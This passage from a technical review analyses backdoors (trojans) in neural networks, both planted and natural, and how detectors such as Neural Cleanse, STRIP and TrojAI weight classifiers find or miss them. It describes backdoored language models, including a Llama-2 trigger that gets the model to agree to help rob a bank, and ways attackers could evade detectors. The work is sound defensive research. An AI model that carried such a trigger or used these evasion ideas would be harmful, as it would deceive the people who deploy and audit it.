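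| Networks | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI Round 0 | 5.73 | 3.44 | – | – |
| MNIST (digits) | 1.06 | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

Many-to-one poisoning lowered the margin on all four sets, by 40% in TrojAI Round 0 but by less than 3% on CIFAR-10. Many-to-many poisoning raised it by about 6% on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Edraki and colleagues suggest that these poisoned examples act like a regulariser and smooth the boundary. A small margin is therefore not a general sign of poisoning. The averages are given without any measure of spread, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

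The direction of the shortest step was more consistent. Edraki and colleagues collected these directions for 6,000 CIFAR-10 images or 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images per network and computed their singular values, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had done for clean networks. The other values fell faster relative to the largest one in poisoned networks than in clean ones, whatever the type of attack. Edraki and colleagues conclude that poisoning creates a dominant direction along which many images cross a boundary.

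One of their figures seems to contradict this, since the first 100 singular values cover 2% *less* of the total in many-to-one networks than in clean networks, but both results can be true. For example, four directions might account for 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% of the total in a clean network, and 50%, 20%, 17% and 13% in a poisoned one. The leading direction is stronger in the poisoned network, but the top three cover 87% instead of 90%.

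In another test, Edraki and colleagues estimated the dominant direction from 40 images per class, scaled it to a fixed length, and added it to the remaining validation images. They judged a network poisoned if it then misclassified at least half of those images. The table gives the share of networks that this test classified correctly.

| Dataset | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
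| MNIST | 80.2% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 81.6% | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 96.1% | 99.4% | 97.8% |

On CIFAR-10 the test separated the two groups almost perfectly, but on MNIST about a fifth of the clean networks also misclassified at least half of the images. These clean networks have a universal perturbation, which is closely related to a natural trojan. Having a dominant direction therefore seems to be a matter of degree, at least on MNIST. The test counts all errors, so it doesn't show whether the networks gave the altered images one particular label, as a trojan requires.

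Edraki and colleagues also conclude that many-to-one poisoning makes the boundary slightly less linear, whereas Wang and colleagues attribute trojans to linearity. Edraki and colleagues examined the boundary around unaltered images, while Wang and colleagues recorded neurons with the trigger present. Both findings could be true if the boundary bends around clean images to make room for a flat trojan region elsewhere.

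### Shortcuts between early and late layers

In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked at which neurons are active together. They trained 70 ResNet18 networks on clean MNIST digits and 70 on a poisoned version, in which digits of one class that had a small mark added were labeled as another class. They ran the poisoned dataset through all 140 networks and calculated the correlation ρ between the activations of every pair of neurons, including pairs in different layers.

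They treated 1 − ρ as the distance between two neurons and linked every pair within a threshold, which they gradually raised. As the threshold rises, separate groups of neurons merge. Loops also appear, and each one disappears when linked triangles fill it. A loop's persistence is the range of thresholds over which it survives.

A small invented network shows how a trojan could create such a loop. Neuron A is in an early layer, B and C are in middle layers, and D is near the output. In the chain A-B-C-D, neighbouring neurons have a correlation of 0.6, and neurons two steps apart have one of 0.3.

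| | Clean network | Network with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A and D | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Threshold at which A and D link | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Threshold at which a ring A–B–C–D forms | None | 0.4 |
| Threshold at which triangles fill the ring | – | 0.7 |
| Persistence | 0 | 0.3 |

In the clean network, triangles have already filled the space between the neurons before A and D link, so no lasting ring forms.

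The 70 poisoned networks differed from the clean ones in two ways, both statistically significant at the 99% level. Their groups of neurons merged at lower thresholds, which means that the neurons were more strongly correlated overall, and their longest-lasting loops had higher persistence. In poisoned networks, these loops often included a strong link between an early and a late layer, which Zheng and colleagues hardly ever saw in clean networks. They interpret this link as a shortcut that makes the output depend heavily on whether early layers have detected the small mark.

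They found a similar difference when they replaced the poisoned data with clean pictures in which they had changed one pixel or small patch at a time, so an investigator can detect the trace without knowing the trigger. A classifier that used 12 such topological features scored 0.97 on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.81 for a classifier that used the correlations directly. The score is the chance of ranking a random poisoned network above a random clean one. In TrojAI's Round 1, the topological method scored 0.87 on ResNet50 networks but only 0.69 on DenseNet121 networks, so the trace is not equally clear in every architecture.

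Zheng and colleagues also prove, using networks with two layers of four neurons, that a clean and a trojaned network can have very different topology. The theorem doesn't show that training usually produces such a difference.

Natural patches might create shortcuts too, since they are also small and local. But the natural trigger that Tao and colleagues found in a vision transformer contained recognisable features of the target class, and a network may need its later layers to respond to those. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, because they gave their clean networks only a mark that those networks ignore. Repeating the analysis on a clean network shown pictures with its own natural trigger could settle the question.

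### Orthogonality and linearity

The measurements so far vary with the type of attack. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried to explain such variation in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They studied 14 attacks and 12 defences, found that the defences often fail on certain attacks, and related these failures to two properties of planted trojans, orthogonality and linearity.

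*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes orthogonality as a right angle between the gradient of the trojan task and that of the ordinary task. A gradient gives the direction in which training should change each weight. Suppose a network has three weights, and its gradient is (3, 4, 0) on clean pictures and (0, 0, 2) on poisoned ones. Their dot product is 3 × 0 + 4 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, so a small step that helps the network learn the trojan has almost no effect on its ordinary accuracy. If the poisoned gradient is (3, 0, 4) instead, the dot product is 9 and the angle is about 69 degrees, so learning one task also helps with the other.

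A trojan is linear if it works through an affine map, which multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants. The target label's score then rises or falls at a constant rate as the input changes. According to the same 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that the trojan in a near-perfectly poisoned network is linear, which agrees with the hyperplane theorem of Wang and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues scored all 14 attacks on orthogonality and linearity, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), their study shows that defences are particularly weak against attacks that score low on either property.

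The definitions suggest that some attacks should depart from the pattern. A label-specific trojan should have low orthogonality because it builds on the network's ordinary ability to recognise classes. Triggers that alter each picture differently, such as warping, should have lower linearity than a fixed patch because they don't put the same pixels in the same places every time.

Many researchers made the related assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in feature space. Qi and colleagues designed the attacks Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch as counter-examples. These attacks don't by themselves show that gradient orthogonality fails, because it is a different property from cluster separation.

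All 14 attacks are planted, but an investigator could also calculate both scores for a natural trojan. They would compute the gradient of the trojan task from clean pictures stamped with the natural trigger and given the target label. If natural triggers exaggerate features that the network uses for its ordinary task, natural trojans should have low orthogonality, like the planted trojans that defences handle worst. This is only a prediction, and it may fail for natural triggers that look like random pixels.

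Knowing the trigger makes such measurements easier. Karayalcin, Krcek and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, assume the trigger is known and identify a "trigger direction" in the activations of networks with planted trojans. Trigger inversion also yields a known trigger, so the same approach could be used to check whether natural trojans in clean transformers have such a direction too.

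### Planted trojans in language models

The TrojAI report has a chapter called "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", but its experiments use planted trojans. Reese and colleagues present the work as a first step that they hope will lead to a similar analysis of natural trojans. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one.

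One experiment compared a clean copy of Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, with two poisoned copies. A trigger word, "thick" in one poisoned copy and "seriously" in the other, made the model answer condescendingly. Each word received more attention in the copy where it was the trigger than in the other two. The word's meaning and position can't explain the difference, because all three copies were given the same prompts. However, the experiment used only five prompts for each trigger, which is a small sample.

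Their other example is less convincing. A poisoned Llama-2 model refused to help rob a bank, but agreed when the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" followed the question. The trigger received a large share of the attention, but it is seven tokens long, and Reese and colleagues summed the attention to all of them, which favours long words. They also compared two answers from the same poisoned model, without a clean Llama-2 as a control.

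In the chapter on interpretability, Reese and colleagues describe an experiment with stricter controls. They used two networks that answer questions about a text. One is clean, and the other gives "playfully" as its answer whenever that word appears in the text. For each of the 12 layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts activations into a list of 16,384 features, most of which are zero for any given word. Some features had recognisable meanings, such as quantity, relative time or music.

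The experiment compares text without a trigger, text with the real trigger, and text with a false trigger that has no effect. It records features only at neutral words such as "2024", so that differences in topic don't distort the comparison. If the autoencoder captures the trojan, the real trigger should change the active features much more in the poisoned network than in the clean one. The chapter also covers trojan detection with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input.

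The false trigger is a useful control because any inserted word changes a network's activations to some extent. Researchers could extend the design to natural trojans by adding texts that contain a word or phrase found by running trigger inversion on the clean network.

### Are linear trojan regions rare in clean networks?

Wang and colleagues write that the kind of flat region a trojan needs "rarely happens for benign models", because modern networks are highly non-linear. But Tao and colleagues report natural trojans in every model they surveyed. The difference is more surprising because Zhenting Wang and Shiqing Ma are authors on both papers.

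Wang and colleagues' remark is an inference from the general shape of neural networks, and they do not count how often such regions occur. They found strong triggers in clean networks when they looked for natural trojans. The table gives their average success rates for triggers covering 2% to 12% of the picture.

| Training data | Clean network | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 87.62% |
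| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 71.88% |
| TrojAI traffic signs | VGG11 | 72.09% |
| TrojAI traffic signs | ResNet18 | 54.33% |

Both groups therefore agree that clean networks can have natural trojans. It remains unclear what "rarely" refers to, and the claims could be reconciled in several ways.

Wang and colleagues may have meant the ideal trojan of their theorem, which makes the network give the target label to every possible stamped input, including noise. Tao and colleagues require only that a trigger work on most real inputs. A natural patch that succeeds on 90% of photographs meets their condition even if the network gives other labels to much of the slice that contains the stamped images.

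"Rarely" could also describe patches instead of networks, since natural triggers can be extremely rare among patches and still exist in every network. A colour patch of 3 × 3 pixels has 27 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10⁶⁵ possible patches. If only one in a billion worked as a trigger, a random patch would almost certainly fail, but there would still be about 10⁵⁶ working patches for an optimiser to find.

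The remaining possibility is that many natural trojans don't depend on linear regions. Both observations would then be correct, but Wang and colleagues would be wrong that linearity causes natural trojans. This reading is the most interesting because it would mean the two kinds of trojan differ inside the network. The first two readings seem more likely to explain the wording, but they leave open whether natural trojan regions are linear.

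A fairly simple measurement could help to decide this. If two pictures carry the same hard-edged patch, their average also carries it, because the pixels under the patch are identical. Suppose the target label leads by 12 points on one stamped picture and by 8 on the other. If the network is linear across the slice, the target should lead by 10 on the average picture. The difference between the actual lead and 10 measures how far the network departs from linearity. An investigator could repeat this for thousands of pairs and record which neurons cross zero.

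The result would need several controls, with patches of the same size and, where possible, the same success rate.

| Network | Patch | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | The planted trigger | Measures the planted trojan |
| Clean | A trigger found by inversion | Measures a natural trojan |
| Poisoned | A trigger found by inversion that recreates the planted one | Shows whether the search itself affects the measurement |
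| Clean | Random pixels | Shows the effect of covering part of the picture |

The third row matters because inversion searches for patches that produce a strong response, so high activations could come from the search rather than from a property of natural trojans. If the recreated trigger differs from the planted one as much as the natural trigger does, the search is the more likely explanation.

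If natural and planted triggers depart from linearity by about the same small amount, and by much less than random patches do, then linear trojan regions are common in clean networks and Wang and colleagues' explanation covers both kinds of trojan. If the planted trigger and its recreated version both show this near-linearity but natural triggers do not, natural trojans probably rely on a different mechanism.

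## Tests of trojan detectors on planted and clean models

Someone inspecting a trained network rarely knows whether it has a trigger or what the trigger would look like. Many detectors therefore search for triggers and treat an unusually small one as evidence of tampering. Clean networks can also have small natural triggers, which produce the same evidence, so the value of these detectors depends on how common such triggers are in clean networks.

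### How Neural Cleanse reaches a verdict

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a three-step test that needs only the network and correctly labelled clean pictures.

1. Choose a label y* and search for the smallest patch that sends pictures of all other classes to it. The search minimises L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), y*) + λ · |m|, where |m| is the sum of the mask's entries.
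2. Repeat the search for every label, which gives one trigger per label.
3. Compare the sizes |m| and flag any label whose trigger is much smaller than the rest.

A solid patch of 4 × 4 pixels has a size of 16. The constant λ sets the weight of size in the search. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still receive the target label.

If an attacker planted a trigger of size 16 for some label, the smallest trigger for that label can't be much larger than 16, almost by definition. Step 3 relies on this and on the assumption that reaching a clean label takes a much larger change. A natural trojan is a case where that assumption fails.

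To decide what "much smaller" means, Wang, Yao and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). They take the median of the sizes, calculate how far each size is from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label is then

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 converts the index to standard deviations when the trigger sizes follow a bell curve. A label counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

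### Two invented networks

Suppose two networks have ten labels each, and the smallest trigger in both has a size of 12.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger sizes | 12, 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55 | 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 47, 49, 51, 53, 55 |
| Median size | 50.5 | 32.5 |
| Distance of 12 from the median | 38.5 | 20.5 |
| MAD | 2.5 | 18 |
| MAD × 1.4826 | 3.7 | 26.7 |
| Index of the smallest trigger | 10.4 | 0.8 |

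Network A's index is far above the cut-off of 2, so the test flags it. This is a correct detection if an attacker planted the trigger of size 12, but a false alarm if the network is clean and the trigger is natural. The calculation gives the same index in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

In network B, the trigger of size 12 could be a planted one among four natural ones. The test now misses it because small triggers are no longer unusual in that network.

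It takes many natural triggers to hide a planted one this way. With four small triggers (12, 14, 15 and 16) and six of sizes 50 to 55, the smallest still has an index of 6.5, because the median resists outliers until they make up about half of the data. In a network with many labels, roughly half would therefore need natural trojans to hide a planted one, while a single natural trojan is enough to cause a false alarm.

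The test also can't work on a network with two labels, such as a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The two trigger sizes are equally far from their median, so each always has an index of 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, even if one trigger is a single word and the other is a whole page.

The 99% requirement gives some protection against false alarms. Tao and colleagues found universal natural patches in CIFAR-10 networks that succeeded 88.31% of the time on average, even though they reported the best of several targets. The search would usually have to enlarge such a patch to push it above 99%, which would make it look less unusual. Planted triggers typically succeed almost every time, so they don't need enlarging.

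### Results on six planted trojans

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six networks with planted trojans. They poisoned four using BadNets, adding a white square to 10–20% of the training images. The other two came from the researchers who developed the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to activate chosen neurons instead of starting from an arbitrary pattern. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2.

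| Network | Labels | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Uninfected labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 0 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 0 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 23 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 0 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0 |

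The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems because there were only five different clean networks. The two Trojan Attack networks started from the same one. If the true false-alarm rate were 45%, all five clean networks would still pass about one time in 20.

Judging by the flagged labels in the last column, a bell curve is a poor guide to how trigger sizes vary, which makes the claimed 95% confidence at an index of 2 doubtful. If trigger sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary labels would have triggers small enough to be flagged by chance. That would be 29 of the 1,283 labels in the YouTube network, close to the 23 that the test flagged, but the clean version of the same network had none. The same calculation predicts 60 for the Trojan Square network, which had one.

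Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that the extra labels are more vulnerable than the rest, so the warning is useful, and that their repair methods can fix these labels too. This is a reasonable reply if the owner wants a safe network, but it does not help an owner who wants to know whether a supplier has cheated.

The recovered triggers did not always match the planted ones. In the four BadNets networks they appeared in the same place and looked roughly similar, though some pixels were missing or had a different colour. In the Trojan Attack networks they appeared elsewhere in the picture, looked different and were about a tenth of the size, so the search may have found another weakness with the same target instead of the planted trojan.

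To compare the recovered triggers with the planted ones, Wang, Yao and colleagues identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the attack. In the BadNets networks, the recovered trigger activated these neurons 74–89% as strongly as the planted one. In the Trojan Attack networks, it activated them only about half as strongly, though still several times more strongly than a clean picture did. The two triggers therefore share at least part of a mechanism. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack has side effects on other neurons, which leave the network open to a wider range of triggers than the attacker intended.

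### Cost and label-specific trojans

The search takes 14.6 seconds per label on the YouTube network, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. On the Trojan Attack networks, a full search can take 17 days. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the ranking of labels settles after about ten rounds of optimisation, so they stopped early for all but the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. Stopping early cut the time for the YouTube network to 1.3 hours, and the search still flagged the infected label, along with nine uninfected ones.

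Label-specific trojans are harder to detect because step 1 searches for a patch that works on every class. A planted trigger that turns only stop signs into speed limit signs doesn't make the "speed limit" label easy to reach from other signs, so that label may not stand out. An investigator could instead search every ordered pair of classes, which would take 1,806 searches for 43 traffic signs. For 1,283 faces, it would take more than 1.6 million searches, or about 278 days at 14.6 seconds each.

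### Searching by neuron, pixel count or feature

ABS, the 2019 detector whose makers reported a natural trojan in a clean CIFAR-10 network, starts with neurons instead of labels. According to Tao and colleagues, it raises the activations of individual neurons to find those an attacker may have compromised, then uses those neurons to search for a patch.

The toy stop-sign network shows why this can work. Setting its trojan neuron's output to 0.1 by hand adds 10 points to "speed limit", which changes the answer on every stop sign, even without the trigger. The investigator can then look for pixels that activate that neuron. But almost any neuron with a positive link to a label can make that label win if its output is high enough, so a scan has to stay close to values that real inputs could produce.

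The method does not distinguish natural trojans from planted ones, because a neuron that learned a strong clue from clean pictures responds to stimulation the same way as one that learned a planted square.

DualTanh, a later detector by Tao and colleagues, changes how the search measures trigger size. Neural Cleanse adds up the mask's entries, so 10 fully covered pixels and 100 pixels covered at a strength of 0.1 both have a size of 10, although a person would see a small solid patch in the first case and a large faint one in the second. DualTanh approximates the number of changed pixels, which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. It represents the positive and negative changes to each pixel with two tanh functions, which flatten out at high and low values.

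All three methods look for patches and are poorly suited to triggers that change a whole picture. A faint cartoon blended into a 32 × 32 picture at a strength of 0.2 has a mask size of 204.8, compared with 16 for a 4 × 4 pixel square. Even if a planted cartoon works perfectly, its mask size may not stand out from those of the triggers for clean labels. A colour filter is even harder for these methods to handle, because no single mask and pattern reproduces it.

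Feature-space inversion tries to solve this by limiting what happens to the network's internal features. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) applies the hyperplane idea to these features. A patch fixes the values of some pixels, and a filter may similarly fix the values of some features. For example, in a layer with four features, a planted filter might set the fourth to about 2 on every picture. The method searches for a transformation that produces such a constant and the target label while changing the picture as little as possible.

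The limit on the change is essential because ordinary members of a class also tend to share feature values. Without it, the search could turn every picture into one of a frog. Even with the limit, a detector that can find planted filters can also find natural ones. Tao and colleagues' feature-space search found natural filter-like triggers in clean CIFAR-10 networks.

### What scanners find in clean networks

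Tao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and DualTanh on 40 clean image classifiers they had downloaded. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural trojans with high success rates, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65, or between 0.6 and 1.6 per network. All of these were patches. Their own search found 315 across all four classes of trigger.

The gap between 65 and 315 shows how much patch-based scanners leave out, but not how well they search, because Tao and colleagues' method looked for 11 types of trigger, some of which the other methods cannot represent. A better comparison would count only patches and use the same target labels and minimum success rate for each method.

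The figures also count triggers, whereas a detector classifies whole networks, so 24 trojans don't necessarily mean 24 false alarms. Neural Cleanse finds a trigger for every label and flags one only if it is unusually small. It might not flag two strong natural triggers in a network if the other labels' triggers are nearly as small.

DualTanh found almost three times as many natural trojans as Neural Cleanse. This helps an owner who wants to know about every weakness, but a better search can make a detector worse at identifying tampering because it finds more triggers that nobody planted. The detector then needs a further test to determine where a trigger came from.

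### Comparing a trigger with the differences between classes

According to Tao and colleagues, EX-RAY (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) found that natural trojans cause many false alarms when scanners look for poisoned networks. To address this, EX-RAY adds a test that compares the features a trigger changes with the features that normally separate the victim class from the target class.

Suppose a network separates dogs from cats mainly by two internal features, one for ear shape and one for whiskers. A search finds a patch that makes the network label dogs as cats. If the patch works by changing those features, it probably exaggerates the features the network already uses to recognize cats, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. If the patch works through a third feature that real cats and dogs rarely activate, EX-RAY treats it as planted.

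This is one of the few tests aimed directly at the difference between natural and injected trojans. A network trained on clean data is unlikely to associate a label with a feature that never helps to predict it, while an attacker's white square depends on such an association.

An attacker who knows about the test could plant a trigger made of ordinary class features. The composite attack already does something similar by using parts of ordinary pictures from another class. The computer-generated hats that Khaddaj and colleagues pasted onto cats are another example, because the network may learn the hat as another ordinary feature of cats.

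EX-RAY could also mistake a natural trigger for a planted one. Natural triggers from a vision transformer contained recognisable parts of the target class, but those from ResNet-50 looked like random pixels. If the random-looking ones act through features that do little to separate the two classes, EX-RAY would call them planted. Measuring this error would require clean networks with known natural triggers of both types, and would show whether EX-RAY detects tampering or just unusual-looking triggers.

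### Filtering inputs with STRIP

Some detectors check each input as it arrives and try to reject any that carries a trigger. STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, blends the input with many clean pictures and checks how much the network's answers vary. An ordinary photograph of a truck becomes hard to recognise when blended with pictures of frogs and ships. But a strong planted trigger may still dominate the blend, so the network keeps giving the target label with high confidence.

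STRIP measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the probabilities the network gives to the labels. With three labels, the entropy is 0.16 bits for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.57 bits for probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An input is suspicious if the entropy is unusually low across its blends.

Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on 20 clean ImageNet networks, using 1,000 clean pictures and the same pictures with a natural trigger added. They set the cut-off so that STRIP wrongly rejected 1% of the clean pictures, and counted a network as protected if fewer than 20% of the pictures with a trigger got past it.

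| Natural trigger | Networks that STRIP protected |
|---|---|
| Universal patch | 3 of 20 |
| Label-specific patch | 1 of 20 |
| Feature-space trigger | None |

The standard was lenient, since a network counted as "protected" even if 199 of the 1,000 altered pictures got past the filter. Tao and colleagues could not build a universal feature-space trigger for some networks, so the last row covers fewer than 20 networks for that type.

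Tao and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of feature the trigger uses. In their account, a planted trigger is an external feature, such as a coloured square, that stands out in any blend. A natural trigger uses features that the network learned from ordinary pictures. The clean pictures in the blend contain similar features, which compete with the trigger, so the network is as uncertain about this blend as about any other.

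A simpler explanation is that natural triggers are weaker. Suppose a planted trigger adds 20 points to the target label's score at full strength and 10 after blending. If another label would lead by 8 points in the blend without the trigger, the model still predicts the target label. A natural trigger that adds 12 points at full strength adds only 6 in the blend, so the model predicts the other label. Both triggers can still have a high attack success rate on unblended pictures. Tao and colleagues did not compare natural triggers with planted ones of equal strength, so their experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

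The result for label-specific patches fits either account. Such a trigger only has to work on images of one class, but STRIP blends in images from other classes, so it would probably also do poorly on planted label-specific trojans. This part of its failure may therefore not be specific to natural trojans.

### Activation Clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for detecting backdoors in training data from untrusted sources. The method takes all examples with one label, records the activations of the network's last hidden layer, and divides them into two clusters. If an attacker has stamped a trigger on images of trucks and relabelled them as frogs, the real frogs and the stamped trucks may form separate clusters, because the network uses different features to classify each group as frogs.

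Any set of points can be split into two clusters, so the investigator has to measure how well separated the clusters are. Tao and colleagues use the Silhouette score in their test of the method. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster, b is the average distance to the points in the other cluster, and the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A point with a = 1 and b = 5 scores 0.8, and a point with a = 2 and b = 2.5 scores 0.2. A high average score suggests that the examples are a mixture.

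With a natural trojan, the training data contain no stamped pictures to find, so Tao and colleagues changed the task. They took the ImageNet validation pictures, added copies with natural triggers, and checked whether these mixed sets scored higher than clean sets.

The scores of the clean and mixed sets overlapped heavily, and many clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones. This held for both patch and feature-space triggers, whether universal or label-specific. Tao and colleagues give the same explanation as for STRIP, that natural triggers use normal features.

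This result supports that explanation better than the STRIP test does, because Activation Clustering involves no blending and a trigger doesn't have to survive at reduced strength. If natural triggers reached the target label through features of their own, the stamped pictures should form a separate group even if the triggers were fairly weak. But clean sets might also score high because a class such as "crane" contains two quite different kinds of picture, and that variety would hide a separate group of stamped ones. Testing a planted trigger on the same networks would show how much of the failure this explains.

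Zheng and colleagues point out that methods like these need the training data, including the poisoned examples, which someone who downloads a network normally doesn't have.

### Looking for tampering in the weights

TrojAI's teams also developed detectors that need no inputs. A weight-analysis detector calculates statistics of a network's weights, such as their average, spread and largest values, and gives them to a separate classifier. The classifier learns from networks that the evaluators have labelled clean or poisoned, and can then classify a new network quickly.

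Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the ranking score Zheng and colleagues used for their topological detector. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The table compares a method based on weight statistics with one that applies a linear classifier to selected weights. The last column gives the best result Reese and colleagues list for other methods.

| Type of network (round) | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other method |
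|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (10) | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification (11) | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Malware detection (12) | 0.99 | – | – |
| Object detection (13) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning (14) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering (15) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning (16) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection (17) | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection (18) | 0.72 | – | – |

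The scores vary as much within a type of network as between types. The linear classifier was nearly perfect in one object-detection round and no better than guessing in the other. The score for weight statistics fell from 0.99 to 0.72 between two rounds of malware detection. A detector that does well on one set of networks may therefore do poorly on another, even for the same task.

Other approaches also did poorly in round 13. One team computed how the weights would change in response to inputs with candidate triggers. This had raised its score from 0.68 to 0.90 on image classifiers, but it scored only 0.51 on the harder object-detection networks. Reese and colleagues suggest that the inputs may have failed to activate the trojans, or that the triggers may have been too varied to produce a consistent pattern. The team scored higher, at 0.76, by recording which classes of object the network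 confused when given those inputs.

A detector with a high AUC can also give poor probabilities. Reese and colleagues report cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and is better when lower. A detector that always answers "50% likely to be poisoned" scores 0.69. In round 16, the linear classifier ranked the networks well, with an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was also 0.69. In round 18, weight statistics had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than always answering 50%.

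AUC also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which depends on where the user sets the cut-off. About half of TrojAI's networks were poisoned, but most networks that people download are presumably clean. If 100 out of 10,000 networks were poisoned, a detector that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would raise 590 alarms, of which only 95 would be correct.

### Neuron order, model size and natural trojans

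An attacker can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. The order also varies between networks trained from different random starting weights. A classifier that looks for a suspicious value at a particular position may therefore look in the wrong place.

One remedy is to sort the weights. If a layer contains the rows (1, 5) and (2, 3), swapping its two neurons reverses the rows, but sorting all four weights gives (1, 2, 3, 5) in either case. On 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge networks trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs.

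On TrojAI's round 11 networks, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers. TrojAI's evaluators usually started from published pre-trained networks and trained them further, so the neurons probably kept their positions, and sorting discarded that useful information. An investigator therefore needs to know something about how a network was trained before deciding whether to sort.

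Reese and colleagues held the dataset and trigger fixed and found that detection became less accurate as networks grew. They suggest that a trojan can be spread over many tiny weight changes in a large network, whereas a small one requires bigger changes to fewer weights. They add that larger networks give the classifier more numbers to learn from, so it needs more example networks to avoid being misled by chance patterns. Their experiment does not separate these two explanations.

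Weight analysis trains a classifier whose "clean" examples are networks that nobody poisoned, even if many of them contain natural trojans. Unlike trigger search, it therefore rewards the classifier for ignoring natural trojans and detecting traces of poisoning.

This makes weight analysis better suited to detecting whether someone tampered with a network. It also means a correct verdict of "clean" doesn't show that the network is safe. For example, the clean VGG16 could pass the test despite its natural patch.

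The classifier may also learn to recognize something narrower than poisoning, such as how one group of evaluators trains its poisoned networks. In a small experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a detector trained on networks with one trigger reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on networks with another. This is some reassurance, but the same laboratory made both sets of networks. A useful further test would be to rank clean networks by the strength of their best natural patch and check whether the detector's scores rise with it. If they don't, the detector is responding to tampering or to the training recipe rather than to the weakness that both kinds of trojan share.

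### Trigger inversion in TrojAI and the case of language models

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion to be "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew larger in later phases. The teams used it on image classifiers, object detectors and text models, but they had to change it substantially for each new kind of network, since a method that recovers a coloured patch does not directly recover a phrase. It also needs far more computation than weight analysis because it requires a separate search for every network.

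Inversion's advantage on large networks makes sense. A trojan can be spread so thinly over the weights that no statistic reveals it, but its trigger must still change the output, which is what inversion detects. Inversion can also wrongly flag natural triggers, because they change the output too.

Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods infeasible for large language models, partly because there are so many possible inputs. The number alone doesn't explain the difficulty. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers, far fewer than the number of possible colour patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Searches for patches still often succeed because gradients show how to adjust each pixel. Tools such as PICCOLO give similar guidance for words.

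The lack of a short list of targets is a bigger obstacle. A trojan might make a language model insert a flaw into code, give a condescending answer or reveal a password, and each of these can be worded in countless ways. Inversion is still possible in principle when the investigator suspects a particular behaviour, such as agreeing to a request that the model normally refuses, because the search can then reward the first words of an agreement. Such a search can miss a trojan with any other effect.

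## Removal trials on injected and natural trojans

If repairs take little effort, it makes sense for an owner to repair every network that has a small trigger, whether the trojan was injected or natural. This only works if the repair removes both kinds. Most removal methods were built for injected trojans, and the few trials on both kinds show a large gap in how well these methods remove them.

### Pruning and distillation

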